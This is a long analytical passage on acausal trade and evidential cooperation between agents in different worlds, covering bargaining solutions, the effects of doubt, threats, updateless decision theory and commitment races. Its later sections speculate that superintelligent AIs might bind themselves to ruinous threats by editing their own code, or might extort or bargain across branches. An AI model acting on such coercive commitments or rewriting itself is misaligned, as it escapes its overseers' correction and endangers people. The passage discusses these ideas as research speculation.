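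One common remedy, range normalisation, sets each agent's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. Oesterheld objects that some agents would then have no reason to join the compromise. If a millionaire and a beggar agree to give their goals equal weight, she spends half her fortune on his goals and gets almost nothing in return. The method can favour one side even when the agents are equally powerful. Suppose one agent cares mainly about an outcome that can rarely be achieved, and the other rates every outcome as either good or bad. Most decisions can change the second agent's score a lot but barely affect the first's, so the compromise nearly always serves the second.

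Another method scales the utilities so that each has the same variance across the possible outcomes. Oesterheld considers it promising because, under certain assumptions, it gives every party the same voting power. Treutlein objects that it can leave a party worse off than it would be without a deal, and a rational party would then refuse to take part. In his example, though, the losing party already has its best possible outcome without a deal, so no other method could have given it a reason to join either.

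His objection also holds when both parties could gain. Suppose Iris can do Paul a favour that costs her 1 and gives him 4, while his favour to her costs him 1 and gives her 0.5. If all four combinations count as equally likely, the standard deviation of her utility is 0.56 and that of his is 2.06. After dividing each utility by its standard deviation, the sum is highest when both do the favour, which leaves Iris with −0.5 and Paul with 3. But if Paul always did his favour and Iris did hers with probability one third, she would gain 0.17 on average and he would gain 0.33.

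Oesterheld suggests requiring that everyone expect the same gain from the compromise. This again requires a common unit for comparing gains, but a poor choice of unit does less harm here, because it changes how the parties divide the gains but still leaves everyone with some. He leaves open what to measure the gains against, and whether a party that contributes more resources should gain more.

People on Earth can't write down the utility functions of distant agents, so Oesterheld also offers rules of thumb. One is to settle a question in favor of the values with the most at stake. Another is to stop working on questions where the cooperating agents are evenly split. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who suggests that charities for and against gun control could redirect matching amounts from their budgets to a cause both sides support.

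### Two bargaining solutions

Bargaining theory avoids the problem of scales by choosing an outcome directly. It starts from a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if there is no deal. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains over that point. Multiplying one party's utility by 100 multiplies every product by 100, so the solution stays the same.

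In the example of the two favours, Paul always does his and Iris does hers with probability p. The product of their gains is (0.5 − p)(4p − 1), which is highest at p = 3/8, where Iris gains 0.125 and Paul gains 0.5. This outcome is still compatible with a common objective, because every efficient outcome maximises some weighted sum of their gains, but here the weights are derived from the bargaining solution.

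The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could get. Treutlein compares it with the Nash solution in a case where three parties divide a surplus of 1 and two of them have the same goal. Every party's largest possible gain is 1, so Kalai–Smorodinsky gives half the surplus to the shared goal and half to the third party's. Nash gives two-thirds to the shared goal, because its gain enters the product of gains twice. Treutlein thinks two parties should count for more than one even if they want the same thing, and so prefers Nash.

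He also thinks that the Nash solution is the better focal point, an answer that people who can't communicate would each choose because they expect the others to choose it. The Nash solution follows from a few simple axioms. One is that if some parties' payoffs are fixed and the rest renegotiate, those parties should end up where they started. It also follows from a model of ordinary haggling in which the parties take turns making offers, with a small risk each time that the talks collapse. As that risk approaches zero, the agreement approaches Nash's. Treutlein's searches on Google Scholar found more than ten times as many papers linking such models to Nash's solution as to Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

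The paper count is weak evidence about what aliens would choose, and Treutlein admits that it may be due to Nash's fame and the fact that his solution came first. The rule's simplicity is a better argument, since anyone looking for a method that doesn't depend on the scale of the utility functions could easily think of multiplying the gains. But this is still a guess about psychology, and Treutlein has no proof that an agent's choice of Nash's solution is evidence that others choose it too.

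### When a partner may not be there

So far the parties have been sure of each other. Treutlein also models agents who are unsure what kinds of partner exist. Suppose there are two kinds of agent with different goals. Each agent gives a probability of q to any other agent being of the other kind, and spends a share s of its resources on that kind's goal. With square-root returns and very many agents, its own output hardly matters, and its expected utility from each of the others is

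(1 − q)√(1 − s) + q√s.

The first term comes from its own kind and the second from the other kind. Without a deal, s is 0 and the utility is 1 − q. The best share is s = q²/((1 − q)² + q²), which raises the utility to √((1 − q)² + q²).

The table's last column uses logarithmic returns instead, where a share x gives a utility of ln(1 + 10,000x). The best s is then almost exactly q.

| Belief q | Best share s (square root) | Gain over no deal (square root) | Gain over no deal (logarithm) |
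|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 41% | 85% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 5.4% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 7% |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.4% |

With square-root returns, doubt reduces the gain twice, because agents who are less likely to have partners also do less for them. Stuart Armstrong, who wrote the series *Acausal trade*, called this the "double decrease". With logarithmic returns, the first few units spent on a neglected goal are so valuable that agents give more than they would with square-root returns, and the gain falls more slowly as doubt grows. Treutlein connects this case with Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", in which reaching any deal matters far more than getting a larger share of it.

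The double decrease is easiest to see with a single possible partner. Suppose that raising the partner's utility by x lowers an agent's own utility by x²/2, and that the same holds for the partner. If each is certain that the other exists, each raises the other's utility by 1 and has a net gain of ½. If each assigns probability q to the other's existence, helping is worthwhile only until the next unit of help would lower the helper's utility by q. Each then loses q²/2 and can expect q² in return, so the expected net gain is q²/2, and halving the probability cuts it to a quarter.

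Doubt can reduce an agent's gain even when the expected number of partners stays the same. For an agent with a linear total, a 1% chance of a hundred partners was worth as much as one certain partner, but that comparison assumed that each partner supplies the same amount in both cases. Suppose an agent has a hundred possible partners, each with a different goal and a 1% chance of existing, and each is equally doubtful about the agent. The expected number of partners is one, but the agent's net gain is 100 × 0.01²/2 = 0.005, a hundredth of the gain from one certain partner. It would take 10,000 such partners to raise the gain to ½.

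A partner's doubts matter as much as the agent's own. *Acausal trade* notes that an agent who is confident that a certain kind of partner is common will still struggle to trade if those partners think agents like it are rare. Rarity does less harm if everyone agrees about it. In one of Treutlein's examples, both kinds of agent think three-quarters of all agents are the first kind. The Nash solution, weighted by how common each kind is, raises the first kind's utility from 0.75 to about 0.92 and the second's from 0.25 to about 0.39. Most of the harm in the table comes from each kind thinking that it is the more common one.

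In Treutlein's model, doubts about whether other agents reason in the right way have the same effect as doubts about whether they exist. However, the model assumes that all agents start with the same beliefs and change them only when they learn what kind of agent they are. Treutlein thinks that without this assumption, the gains from trade could be smaller or the analysis could fail altogether.

### Comparative advantage between universes

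The gains in these examples depend on diminishing returns. Linear agents can also gain if their worlds are suited to producing different things, which was not the case in the steel example with the queen and king. *Universes can specialize* argues that most of the gains from acausal trade will come from such differences, because other universes may have different laws of physics and be far better at producing what an agent wants.

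Suppose universe A can produce 400 widgets, 1,200 diamonds, or any proportional mix of the two, and universe B can produce 100 widgets or 100 diamonds. The owner of A wants only widgets and the owner of B wants only diamonds, no matter which universe the goods are in.

| Production | Widgets in total | Diamonds in total |
|---|---|---|
| Each owner makes what they want | 400 | 100 |
| B makes only widgets; A uses an eighth of its resources for diamonds | 450 | 150 |

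Both owners gain from trade even though universe A is better at making both goods. Making a widget means giving up three diamonds in A but only one in B, so it is more efficient for B to make widgets.

Doubt affects this trade too, but here the trade fails below a sharp threshold. Suppose each owner assigns probability q to the other existing and keeping the deal. If A's owner gives up x widgets, B's owner can expect 3xq diamonds in return for 100, and A's owner can expect 100q widgets in return for x. Both can gain only if 3q² exceeds 1, so no terms work once q falls below about 0.58. If A's advantage in diamonds were a million to one instead of three to one, some terms would work for any q above 0.001.

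A common objective is a poor guide to trades between linear agents. Suppose both owners value a widget at w diamonds. If w is above 3, both universes make only widgets, and if w is between 1 and 3, A makes only diamonds and B only widgets. Either way, one owner is worse off than with no deal. The deal in the table is optimal only if w is exactly 3, and then the objective has the same value however much of A is used for diamonds. Oesterheld found the same problem with the cakes, where no set of weights reliably benefits all three players.

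Treutlein shows how such ties can make partners miscoordinate. If two parties can exchange utility one for one, each may choose a different way of reaching the same total, and one of them may end up worse off than with no deal. He thinks this is unlikely in practice, because both would have to face exactly the same constant rate of exchange. With smoothly diminishing returns, each party normally has a single best choice under the objective.

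*Universes can specialize* acknowledges that its market analogy may be wrong. If everyone maximises a combined utility function instead of trading, comparative advantage may not matter. Competition also affects how much a supplier receives. If Alice badly wants one small pattern placed somewhere in our universe, many others here could supply it, so whoever does would receive little more than compensation for the resources used.

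One reader objected to the post by asking how anyone benefits from goods that can't be delivered. This is a problem only for people who care about nothing outside their own universe. Another argued, as a causal decision theorist would, that output in other universes is fixed whatever we do, and the post's author replied by appealing to Newcomb's problem.

The second reader argued that societies that sacrifice their own interests in this way would seldom survive. If so, partners would be rare, and trade would be worthwhile only when the advantages were very large. A third reader suggested that most minds might end up with similar values, leaving little to trade. The post had already conceded that trade would be pointless if values agreed completely.

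Anthony DiGiovanni and Emery Cooper, two researchers the author consulted, broadly accepted the case for specialisation, but Cooper expected goods that serve several values at once to matter too. For example, agents with many different values care about groups of complex minds and could pool resources to create them. The author thinks such compromises matter less and doubts they can do much for agents with rigid goals, such as one that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples.

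### Disagreement points and threats

The Nash solution depends on what happens without a deal. The agents in *Acausal trade* treat no trade as the default. Treutlein's first candidate for this outcome is effectively the same, with each party pursuing its own goals in its own world and ignoring the rest. His second comes from Nash, who let the parties choose what they would do if the talks failed, knowing that this choice would affect the bargain. A party might then choose something that harms itself a little if it harms the other party much more.

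One of Treutlein's examples is in effect a prisoner's dilemma in which the second party can also attack. The labels in the table are added for clarity, and the first party's payoff comes first.

| First party's choice | Second cooperates | Second defects | Second attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| Defects | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

Without a deal, both parties defect and get 3 each. The Nash solution from this disagreement point is mutual cooperation, which gives them 4 each. But if the second party would attack when there is no deal, the disagreement point becomes −3 for the first party and 2 for the second, and the Nash solution gives them 2.5 and 4.75. (Treutlein reports 5.5 and 2.75, which are the gains over the disagreement point.) The first party then cooperates every time but gets less than the 3 it would have got if neither side had thought of bargaining.

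Evidential reasoning doesn't rule this out. Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium, in which each party's act is the best available given what that act indicates about the others. Mutual cooperation between twins is one example. Treutlein proves that an outcome is such an equilibrium if everyone does at least as well as they would if each pursued their own goals. The Nash solution based on threats is also a dependency equilibrium. Many different terms therefore meet the condition, and it doesn't determine which of them to choose.

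Treutlein doubts that threats should count in evidential cooperation, because nobody makes an explicit threat, humans can't credibly commit themselves to harmful acts, and rational agents should arguably refuse to give in to coercion. But he doesn't rule them out, because evidential cooperation doesn't involve explicit bargaining either. If bargaining theory is still a useful guide to what distant agents will do, its account of threats may be too.

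According to *Acausal trade*, only agents with something to lose in other worlds can be extorted. A partner in another world can refuse to make paperclips for an agent that wants only paperclips, but it can't reduce the number there below zero. It can, however, harm an agent that wants to prevent suffering by creating more of it. If threats did set the terms, they would therefore favour agents that want things made over agents that want things prevented. When two agents' goals are directly opposed, one may have nothing to offer the other except to stop pursuing its own goal.

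### Groups that do better alone

A bargaining solution assumes that either everyone agrees or nobody does. But some agents might do better by cooperating only with each other. Treutlein calls an outcome stable if no group can guarantee all its members more by leaving, and shows that the Nash solution can be unstable.

In his example, three parties each get 3 if they pursue only their own goals. The first two can help each other with little sacrifice, which gets them 5 each. They can also help the third a great deal, but it can do little for them. The Nash solution gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67, so the first two would do better to leave and trade only with each other. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fails in the same way. An outcome in which the first two get 5 each and the third gets 3 is stable.

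Sometimes no stable outcome gives everyone at least what they would have had without cooperation. In another of Treutlein's examples, the first two parties happen to benefit the third when they pursue their own goals, and the three get 5, 5 and 15. A deal between all three could give them 6, 6 and 17. But the first two also share a goal, and by pursuing it together they can get 8 each. A stable outcome must therefore give each of them at least 8, which leaves the third with at most 5. The third party would call this a loss of 10, but the other two have not threatened it, only stopped doing something that happened to help it.

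Treutlein concludes that pursuing one's own goals may be the wrong disagreement point. He proves that stable outcomes always exist if utilities are sums of separate contributions and any group that leaves must assume the others will form whichever efficient coalitions are worst for it. He therefore suggests that the disagreement point should be the most each party could guarantee itself under that assumption. In the last example, this would be 5 for each of the three parties.

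This change makes stable outcomes possible, but the Nash solution may not be one of them. Starting from 5 for each party, the largest product of gains comes from giving the first two 7 each and the third 11, but the first two could still get 8 each by leaving. To avoid this, the parties would have to limit the choice to stable outcomes before maximising the product, and each would have to think of this independently.

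Agents with different ideas of fairness may also form separate groups. *Acausal trade* predicts that those that accept the widest range of deals will belong to the largest networks, though they will probably earn less from each partner. An agent that insists on its own exact terms gets more from each partner but may find few that accept them.

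## Whether the reason to keep the bargain survives

Once the parties agree on terms, each has to carry out its side in its own world, where its partner can't see or punish a breach. By then, each party usually knows which world it is in. One that finds its own world is rich may wonder why it should still keep the bargain.

Suppose two worlds have equal weight and hold 100 units each, and each of two parties owns one world. Under the deal, each party gives up 10 units, which produce 20 for its partner. With a square-root utility curve, the deal has higher utility in advance under all three definitions. The table gives the utility of giving up the 10 units, followed by the utility of keeping everything. In the third and fourth columns, the agent knows it is in the world it owns, but both worlds keep their weight of ½, as they do if weights measure how real a world is or how much the agent cares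 about it.

| Definition | Before learning its location | After, if the partner's act matches its own | After, if the partner pays regardless | Reason to pay after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-world | 6.98 / 5 | 9.49 / 10 | 9.49 / 10 | Only updateless choice or an earlier commitment |
| World-by-world | 6.98 / 5 | 6.98 / 5 | 6.98 / 7.24 | Yes, if the partner's act depends on its own |
| Pooled | 7.42 / 7.07 | 7.42 / 7.07 | 7.42 / 7.75 | Yes, if the partner's act depends on its own |

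The own-world agent loses by paying, whatever its partner does. The world-by-world and pooled agents gain by paying if the partner's act matches theirs, but they would do better to keep everything if the partner were going to pay anyway. A causal decision theorist treats the partner's act as fixed, so it refuses under all three definitions. If the weights are only beliefs about which world the agent is in, the world-by-world and pooled agents have no more reason to pay than the own-world agent.

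### Paying after the coin has landed

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a version of the coin toss in which the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails. The agent had no chance to sign a contract fining itself $1,000 for refusing, and it will never meet the predictor again. Paying was the better policy before the toss, so an updateless agent pays, even though this leaves it $100 poorer with nothing in return. A postscript supposes that the coin lands tails in nearly all quantum branches, in which case even an agent that cares about other branches would gain almost nothing by paying.

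One reader proposed a harsher version of the bargain, in which someone is asked to murder fifteen people in return for the secrets of safe AI, which they would have received only if the coin had landed heads. Another replied that anyone who seemed to face such an offer should think it more likely that they had gone insane.

Whether paying is the best policy also depends on the odds of meeting other predictors. A commenter imagined one that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Nesov's predictor. An agent that will meet exactly one of the two should plan to pay only if the chance of meeting the second is below about 33%. An updateless agent sticks to that plan even after meeting the first.

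The case for paying is stronger if the offer is symmetrical. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. Agents who pay end up $9,900 richer either way, and those who refuse get nothing. An evidential agent can pay even after seeing the coin, because paying is good evidence of what it would have done had the coin landed the other way. But an own-world agent that insures itself across worlds faces Nesov's asymmetrical version, since it pays in the world where it is rich and its counterpart collects in another.

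*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) discusses why an agent that is not already updateless would act as updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends. One reason is that the agent has made a general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have wanted to commit to. This reason suits an own-world agent, but the commitment covers only bargains that the agent would have endorsed given its beliefs at the time. Another reason is that the agent cares about the unobserved world itself, as world-by-world and pooled agents do.

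An agent may also suspect that it is in a simulation run by the predictor, in which case paying now could earn the real reward. But this requires doubting the predictor's honesty, and the example stipulates that the predictor is honest. Finally, an agent may become updateless because it has rejected the alternatives. These need a theory of what to infer from one's own existence, and such theories can lead an agent to accept sets of bets that together guarantee a loss. The post presents this as the most persuasive reason, but it doesn't tell the agent which prior to use.

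### Deals made before anyone exists

If an agent should ignore how the coin landed, perhaps it should also ignore its own existence and values. *Acausal trade* describes a version of this idea called "waiting souls", in which a disembodied representative of each utility function negotiates before the universe begins. This resembles John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be.

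Weighting the utilities equally would create a discontinuity, because an agent with a one in a trillion chance of existing would count as much as one that was sure to exist, while an agent with no chance of existing would not count at all. Armstrong therefore weights each utility by the probability that its agent exists. For two agents, the objective becomes p₁u₁ + p₂u₂. The first agent helps the second until raising u₂ by one more unit would lower u₁ by p₂/p₁ units. The second helps the first until raising u₁ by one more unit would lower u₂ by p₁/p₂ units. If both probabilities fall by the same factor, these ratios stay the same, so neither agent helps less and the double decrease disappears.

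Armstrong's "existing souls" version counts a utility only if its agent exists. An agent that knows it exists therefore weights its partner's utility by the probability that the partner exists too, and the double decrease returns. If the two can't both exist, neither does anything for the other.

Neither version guarantees that both sides benefit. Suppose raising the partner's utility by x lowers the helper's own utility by x²/2, and that one agent exists with probability 0.8 and the other, independently, with probability 0.2.

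| Rule | Likely agent gives | Unlikely agent gives | Expected change for likely agent | Expected change for unlikely agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting souls, equal weights | 1 | 1 | −0.20 | +0.70 |
| Waiting souls, weighted by probability | 0.25 | 4 | +0.78 | −1.40 |
| Existing souls, equal weights | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.11 | −0.03 |

The last row counts each agent's utility only where that agent exists. One side loses under every rule. If the waiting souls gave the unlikely agent 60% of the likely agent's weight, both would gain about 0.2, but they would have to bargain to find such a figure. Armstrong also considers agents that join only if they would gain, and so would refuse any rule under which they lose.

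The argument for honouring such deals is consistency. Someone who pays after the coin lands tails is already choosing as if they didn't know the result, and it seems arbitrary to go back to before the toss but not to before their birth. However, a commitment needs somebody to make it. An agent can profit from committing today to pay future muggers, because it may meet some. But it has its own values from the moment it exists, so it gains nothing by promising to serve values it might have had instead. An agent that never exists can't return the favour either. The argument against seems stronger to me, except when worlds without the agent are real and it cares what happens in them. A deal with their inhabitants is then ordinary acausal trade.

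*Acausal trade* excludes these deals to avoid ending up with one universal utility function. A similar idea came up in the discussion under Dai's *Indexical Uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009). If possible agents can trade, Dai asked, shouldn't all sufficiently reflective agents in all possible worlds adopt a single compromise set of preferences? Nesov replied that they could keep their own preferences and still cooperate, provided the whole arrangement was better for them than cooperating in smaller groups.

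A reader objected that human values are so complicated that they would get almost no weight among all possible values. Nesov answered that an AI only needs to consider agents that would help it in return, rather than all possible values, and can give more weight to the agents that were more likely to exist. An AI can identify such agents more easily if its history and theirs were the same until recently. On this account, the bargain holds only between parties whose histories split recently enough that they can still work out who would repay them.

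### 10% of worlds or 10% confidence

The 10-to-90 division in *Even if we lose, we win* assumes that the uncertainty is environmental, meaning some branches succeed and others fail. Logical uncertainty is about facts that are the same in every branch, such as whether a particular alignment method can work. Researchers might reasonably give themselves a 10% chance of success, but a paperclip AI could later work out that they had chosen the same bad plan in almost every branch. The survivors would then be too rare to compensate the AI, which was Soares's worry.

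The post suggests researchers could choose their plan with a quantum random number generator. Suppose exactly one of ten plans works, the same one in every branch, and nobody knows which. If every branch tries the same plan, they all succeed with 10% probability and all fail with 90%. Either way there is no trade, because successful and failed branches never both exist. If the generator picks the plan, it is certain that one-tenth of branches will succeed.

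Without trade, a world-by-world agent with the square-root curve has an expected utility of 0.10 in both cases. But the generator creates winners who can trade with the losers, and the 10-to-90 division then raises the agent's expected utility to 0.32. A pooled agent gains the same amount from the generator alone, because its total used to be 1 with a probability of 10% and otherwise 0, and is now certain to be 0.1. The curve matters to the pooled agent here because it was unsure of the total before.

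Both agents would accept a lower average chance of success. If the favourite plan had a 19% chance and the other nine had 9% each, choosing at random would cut the average from 19% to 10% but raise expected utility from 0.19 to 0.32. A linear agent would stick with the favourite. A commenter on the post pointed out that choosing at random makes little difference if the chance of success is really about 10⁻²⁵, since it only helps if some of the plans work.

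The paperclip AI could instead ignore what it had worked out and bargain using the original 10%. This is updateless choice about logic, which is harder to justify than ignoring the result of a coin toss. *Disentangling four motivations* considers a predictor that bets on a digit of π instead of tossing a coin. If the digit is odd, it is odd in every branch, so no branch has a counterpart who collects the reward. The post argues that giving weight to an outcome known to be impossible needs further justification.

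One comment on it proposes a negotiation among three agents. The first knows the digit is odd, the second doesn't know whether it is odd or even, and the third is a hypothetical agent for which it is even. The first can deal with the second, which still has reason to deal with the third. But the first must want something from the second, and an AI that cares only about worlds that actually exist may not.

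### Location and the axiom of independence

Expected utility theory relies on the axiom of independence. For any outcomes A, B and C and any probability p, an agent should prefer A to B exactly when it prefers "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C". If only one of the two possibilities will happen, the other shouldn't affect how A compares with B. Dai argues that this reasoning can fail when p is the probability of being at a certain place, because the outcomes at every place really happen.

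In Dai's example, a woman and her new copy wake in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives A to the original and B to the copy. The woman wants at least one of them to be immune. Exactly one vaccine works, and she has no idea which. She and her copy reason alike, so they press the same button. A and B each have a 50% chance of success, while C is certain to succeed. But from inside one room, C is an even lottery between A and B. By the axiom, someone indifferent between A and B should also be indifferent between either one and any lottery over the two.

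Whether a utility function has this problem depends on how it combines the worlds. Suppose an agent values gardens and libraries in two equally weighted worlds, with utility √G + √L. It can choose 100 gardens in each world, 100 libraries in each, or 100 gardens in one and 100 libraries in the other. A world-by-world agent gets a utility of 10 from all three plans, as independence requires. A pooled agent gets 10 from either uniform plan and 14.14 from the mixed one. With a single good and a known total, the pooled agent would also satisfy independence, because it would rank plans by a weighted sum.

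The pooled agent isn't incoherent. If "gardens there and libraries here" counts as one outcome, the axiom still applies to gambles between outcomes of that kind. But then, as Dai says of the vaccines, the probability of being in a particular place no longer affects the decision. Nesov therefore suggests that agents should compare whole strategies, then follow the best one in the situation they recognise.

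He also claims that independence fails for ordinary uncertainty, since possible worlds can trade with each other. This claim is too strong, because the axiom combines A and B with the same C, whereas in the counterfactual mugging, paying on tails changes what happens on heads. One critic replied that if possible futures seem to interact, the agent has described them wrongly. Describing each option as a complete policy solves that problem, although the critic would still keep the $100 on the grounds that the game is over.

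### A multiverse with a fixed total

Under the many-worlds interpretation, the quantum state of the universe evolves deterministically. Some people conclude that the total utility across all branches is fixed, so an agent that cares about every branch has no reason to choose one act over another. They think it makes sense to care only about one's own branch.

This confuses the weight of the branches with what they contain. The weights always sum to 1, but nothing in physics keeps the amount of value constant. In the deal between the two 100-unit worlds, the weighted total is 55 if both parties keep the bargain and 50 if neither does. Determinism implies that the initial conditions allow only one of these histories, but the agent doesn't know which one until it has decided, and its deliberation helps bring that history about. Caring only about one's own branch doesn't avoid determinism, because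 the same equations determine what happens there. If determinism made choosing between trades pointless, it would also make choosing whether to eat dinner pointless.

The causal decision theorist's objection to acausal trade is a separate one, and it would arise in an indeterministic universe too.

### How much correlation is enough

Agents that differ from each other may be only weakly correlated, and the terms of the deal determine how much that matters. In the table of 100-unit worlds, the world-by-world agent loses 0.26 by keeping the bargain and gains 2.24 if its partner keeps it, so keeping it is worthwhile if doing so makes the partner at least 11.5 percentage points more likely to do the same. The pooled agent needs about 50 points, because it gives up 5 units of its weighted total to gain 10. In the 10-to-90 division, the aligned AI would need 24 points and the paperclip AI 49. Agents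 with less need for insurance require stronger evidence that their partner will keep the bargain.

Two very different AIs might not reach those figures. Oesterheld replied that faint correlations add up over a vast number of agents, but an agent's choice is also evidence about agents that share its values, and each of them loses utility by keeping the bargain. Suppose that the two kinds of agent are equally common, and that keeping the bargain makes each partner c percentage points more likely to keep it and each agent of one's own kind k points more likely. A partner that keeps it adds 4.47 to the utility of its world, and an agent of one's own kind that keeps it takes 0.51 from the utility of its own. Keeping the bargain is then worthwhile if c is more than about 0.115k.

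So a correlation of one point is enough if it is the same with every agent. But an agent whose choice moves like-minded agents by 50 points and its partners by 5 should keep everything, no matter how many agents there are. A weak correlation is therefore less of a problem than one whose strength differs between like-minded agents and partners.

The correlation may also run in only one direction, perhaps because some agents know more than others. Suppose Ann's choice is evidence about Ben's, Ben's is evidence about Cal's, and Cal's is evidence about Ann's. If Ann helps Ben because her choice is evidence about his, then by the same reasoning Ben helps Cal and Cal helps Ann. Ann then gets help only from Cal, and her choice is weaker evidence about Cal's. If she instead helps Cal because Cal's choice is evidence about hers, then by the same reasoning Ben helps her, and her choice is good evidence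 that he does.

Armstrong's technical report on anthropic decision theory describes another source of correlation, "self-confirming linkings". These are beliefs about how the agents' decisions are connected that are true if the agents hold them. If all the agents believe they will choose alike, and act on that belief, they do choose alike. Armstrong uses open promises to establish these links. Agents in separate worlds can't hear each other's promises, so each would have to infer what the others would promise.

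### Partners nobody can predict

An agent in another world can only know about agents here through general facts, such as how often life evolves and what evolved minds tend to want, so an agent with unusual values can't announce that it exists. *Acausal trade* concludes that if all agents are unusual enough, and their utilities distinct enough, there may be no trade.

Suppose there are 100 equally common kinds of agent, each with its own goal and square-root returns on resources. An agent that keeps its whole world for its own goal has an expected utility of 0.01. If every kind divides its world equally among all 100 goals, this rises to 0.1. But if the agent divides its world and none of the others include its goal, it falls to 0.001. The agent gains only if more than about 9% of the others include its goal.

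Partners therefore need only a rough idea of which goals are common, and reason to think that agents with those goals would reciprocate. This is much easier than predicting each partner individually, though it favours agents with common goals. An agent that has good reason to think its goals are very strange should not take part. Evidential cooperation has the same problem, because an agent that needs no model of how its partners reason still has to know what they want.

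### Racing to commit first

An agent that relies on commitment to keep its bargains also has a reason to commit early, which can be dangerous. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, compares the situation to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins. Agents that consider only consequences will threaten anyone likely to give in, and will themselves give in to credible threats, so each wants to commit first.

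Between possible worlds, committing "first" means committing before working out the partner's commitment, regardless of the time in either world. An agent that works out its partner's commitment before making its own will adapt to it. Kokotajlo describes becoming updateless as making a great many commitments at once. Agents that can predict each other's reasoning are therefore under pressure to become updateless before they have thought carefully about what they are committing to.

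The worst outcome is that both sides make incompatible commitments without knowing of each other's. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash solution allows, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, so they go to war when they meet. In the earlier example of three parties dividing a surplus, the two with a shared goal could claim two-thirds by Nash's rule while the third claimed half by the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Their claims would add up to seven-sixths of the surplus, and each side would see the other's as bullying.

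Kokotajlo argues that even a superintelligent AI could be stuck with a foolish commitment, because the race encourages AIs to commit while they are still foolish. People seldom carry out ruinous threats, but an AI could bind itself to do so by editing its own code. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is serious, but recalls resolving to be updateless on first learning of the idea, and later being glad that no real commitment had been possible.

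*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an artificial superintelligence could resist this kind of influence by not simulating the other side until it had committed. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might prevent disaster if both sides raced and their demands overlapped slightly.

Own-world agents have the most need to commit early, because without a commitment or updateless choice they have no reason to keep the bargain once they know which world they are in. Agents that care about both worlds can first find out which world they are in and learn something about their partners. But they can't keep learning indefinitely, because an agent that knows exactly what its partner will do is in the same position as the player who heard the postal worker's news. Like that player, it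 will keep the bargain only if it had already adopted a policy of doing so.
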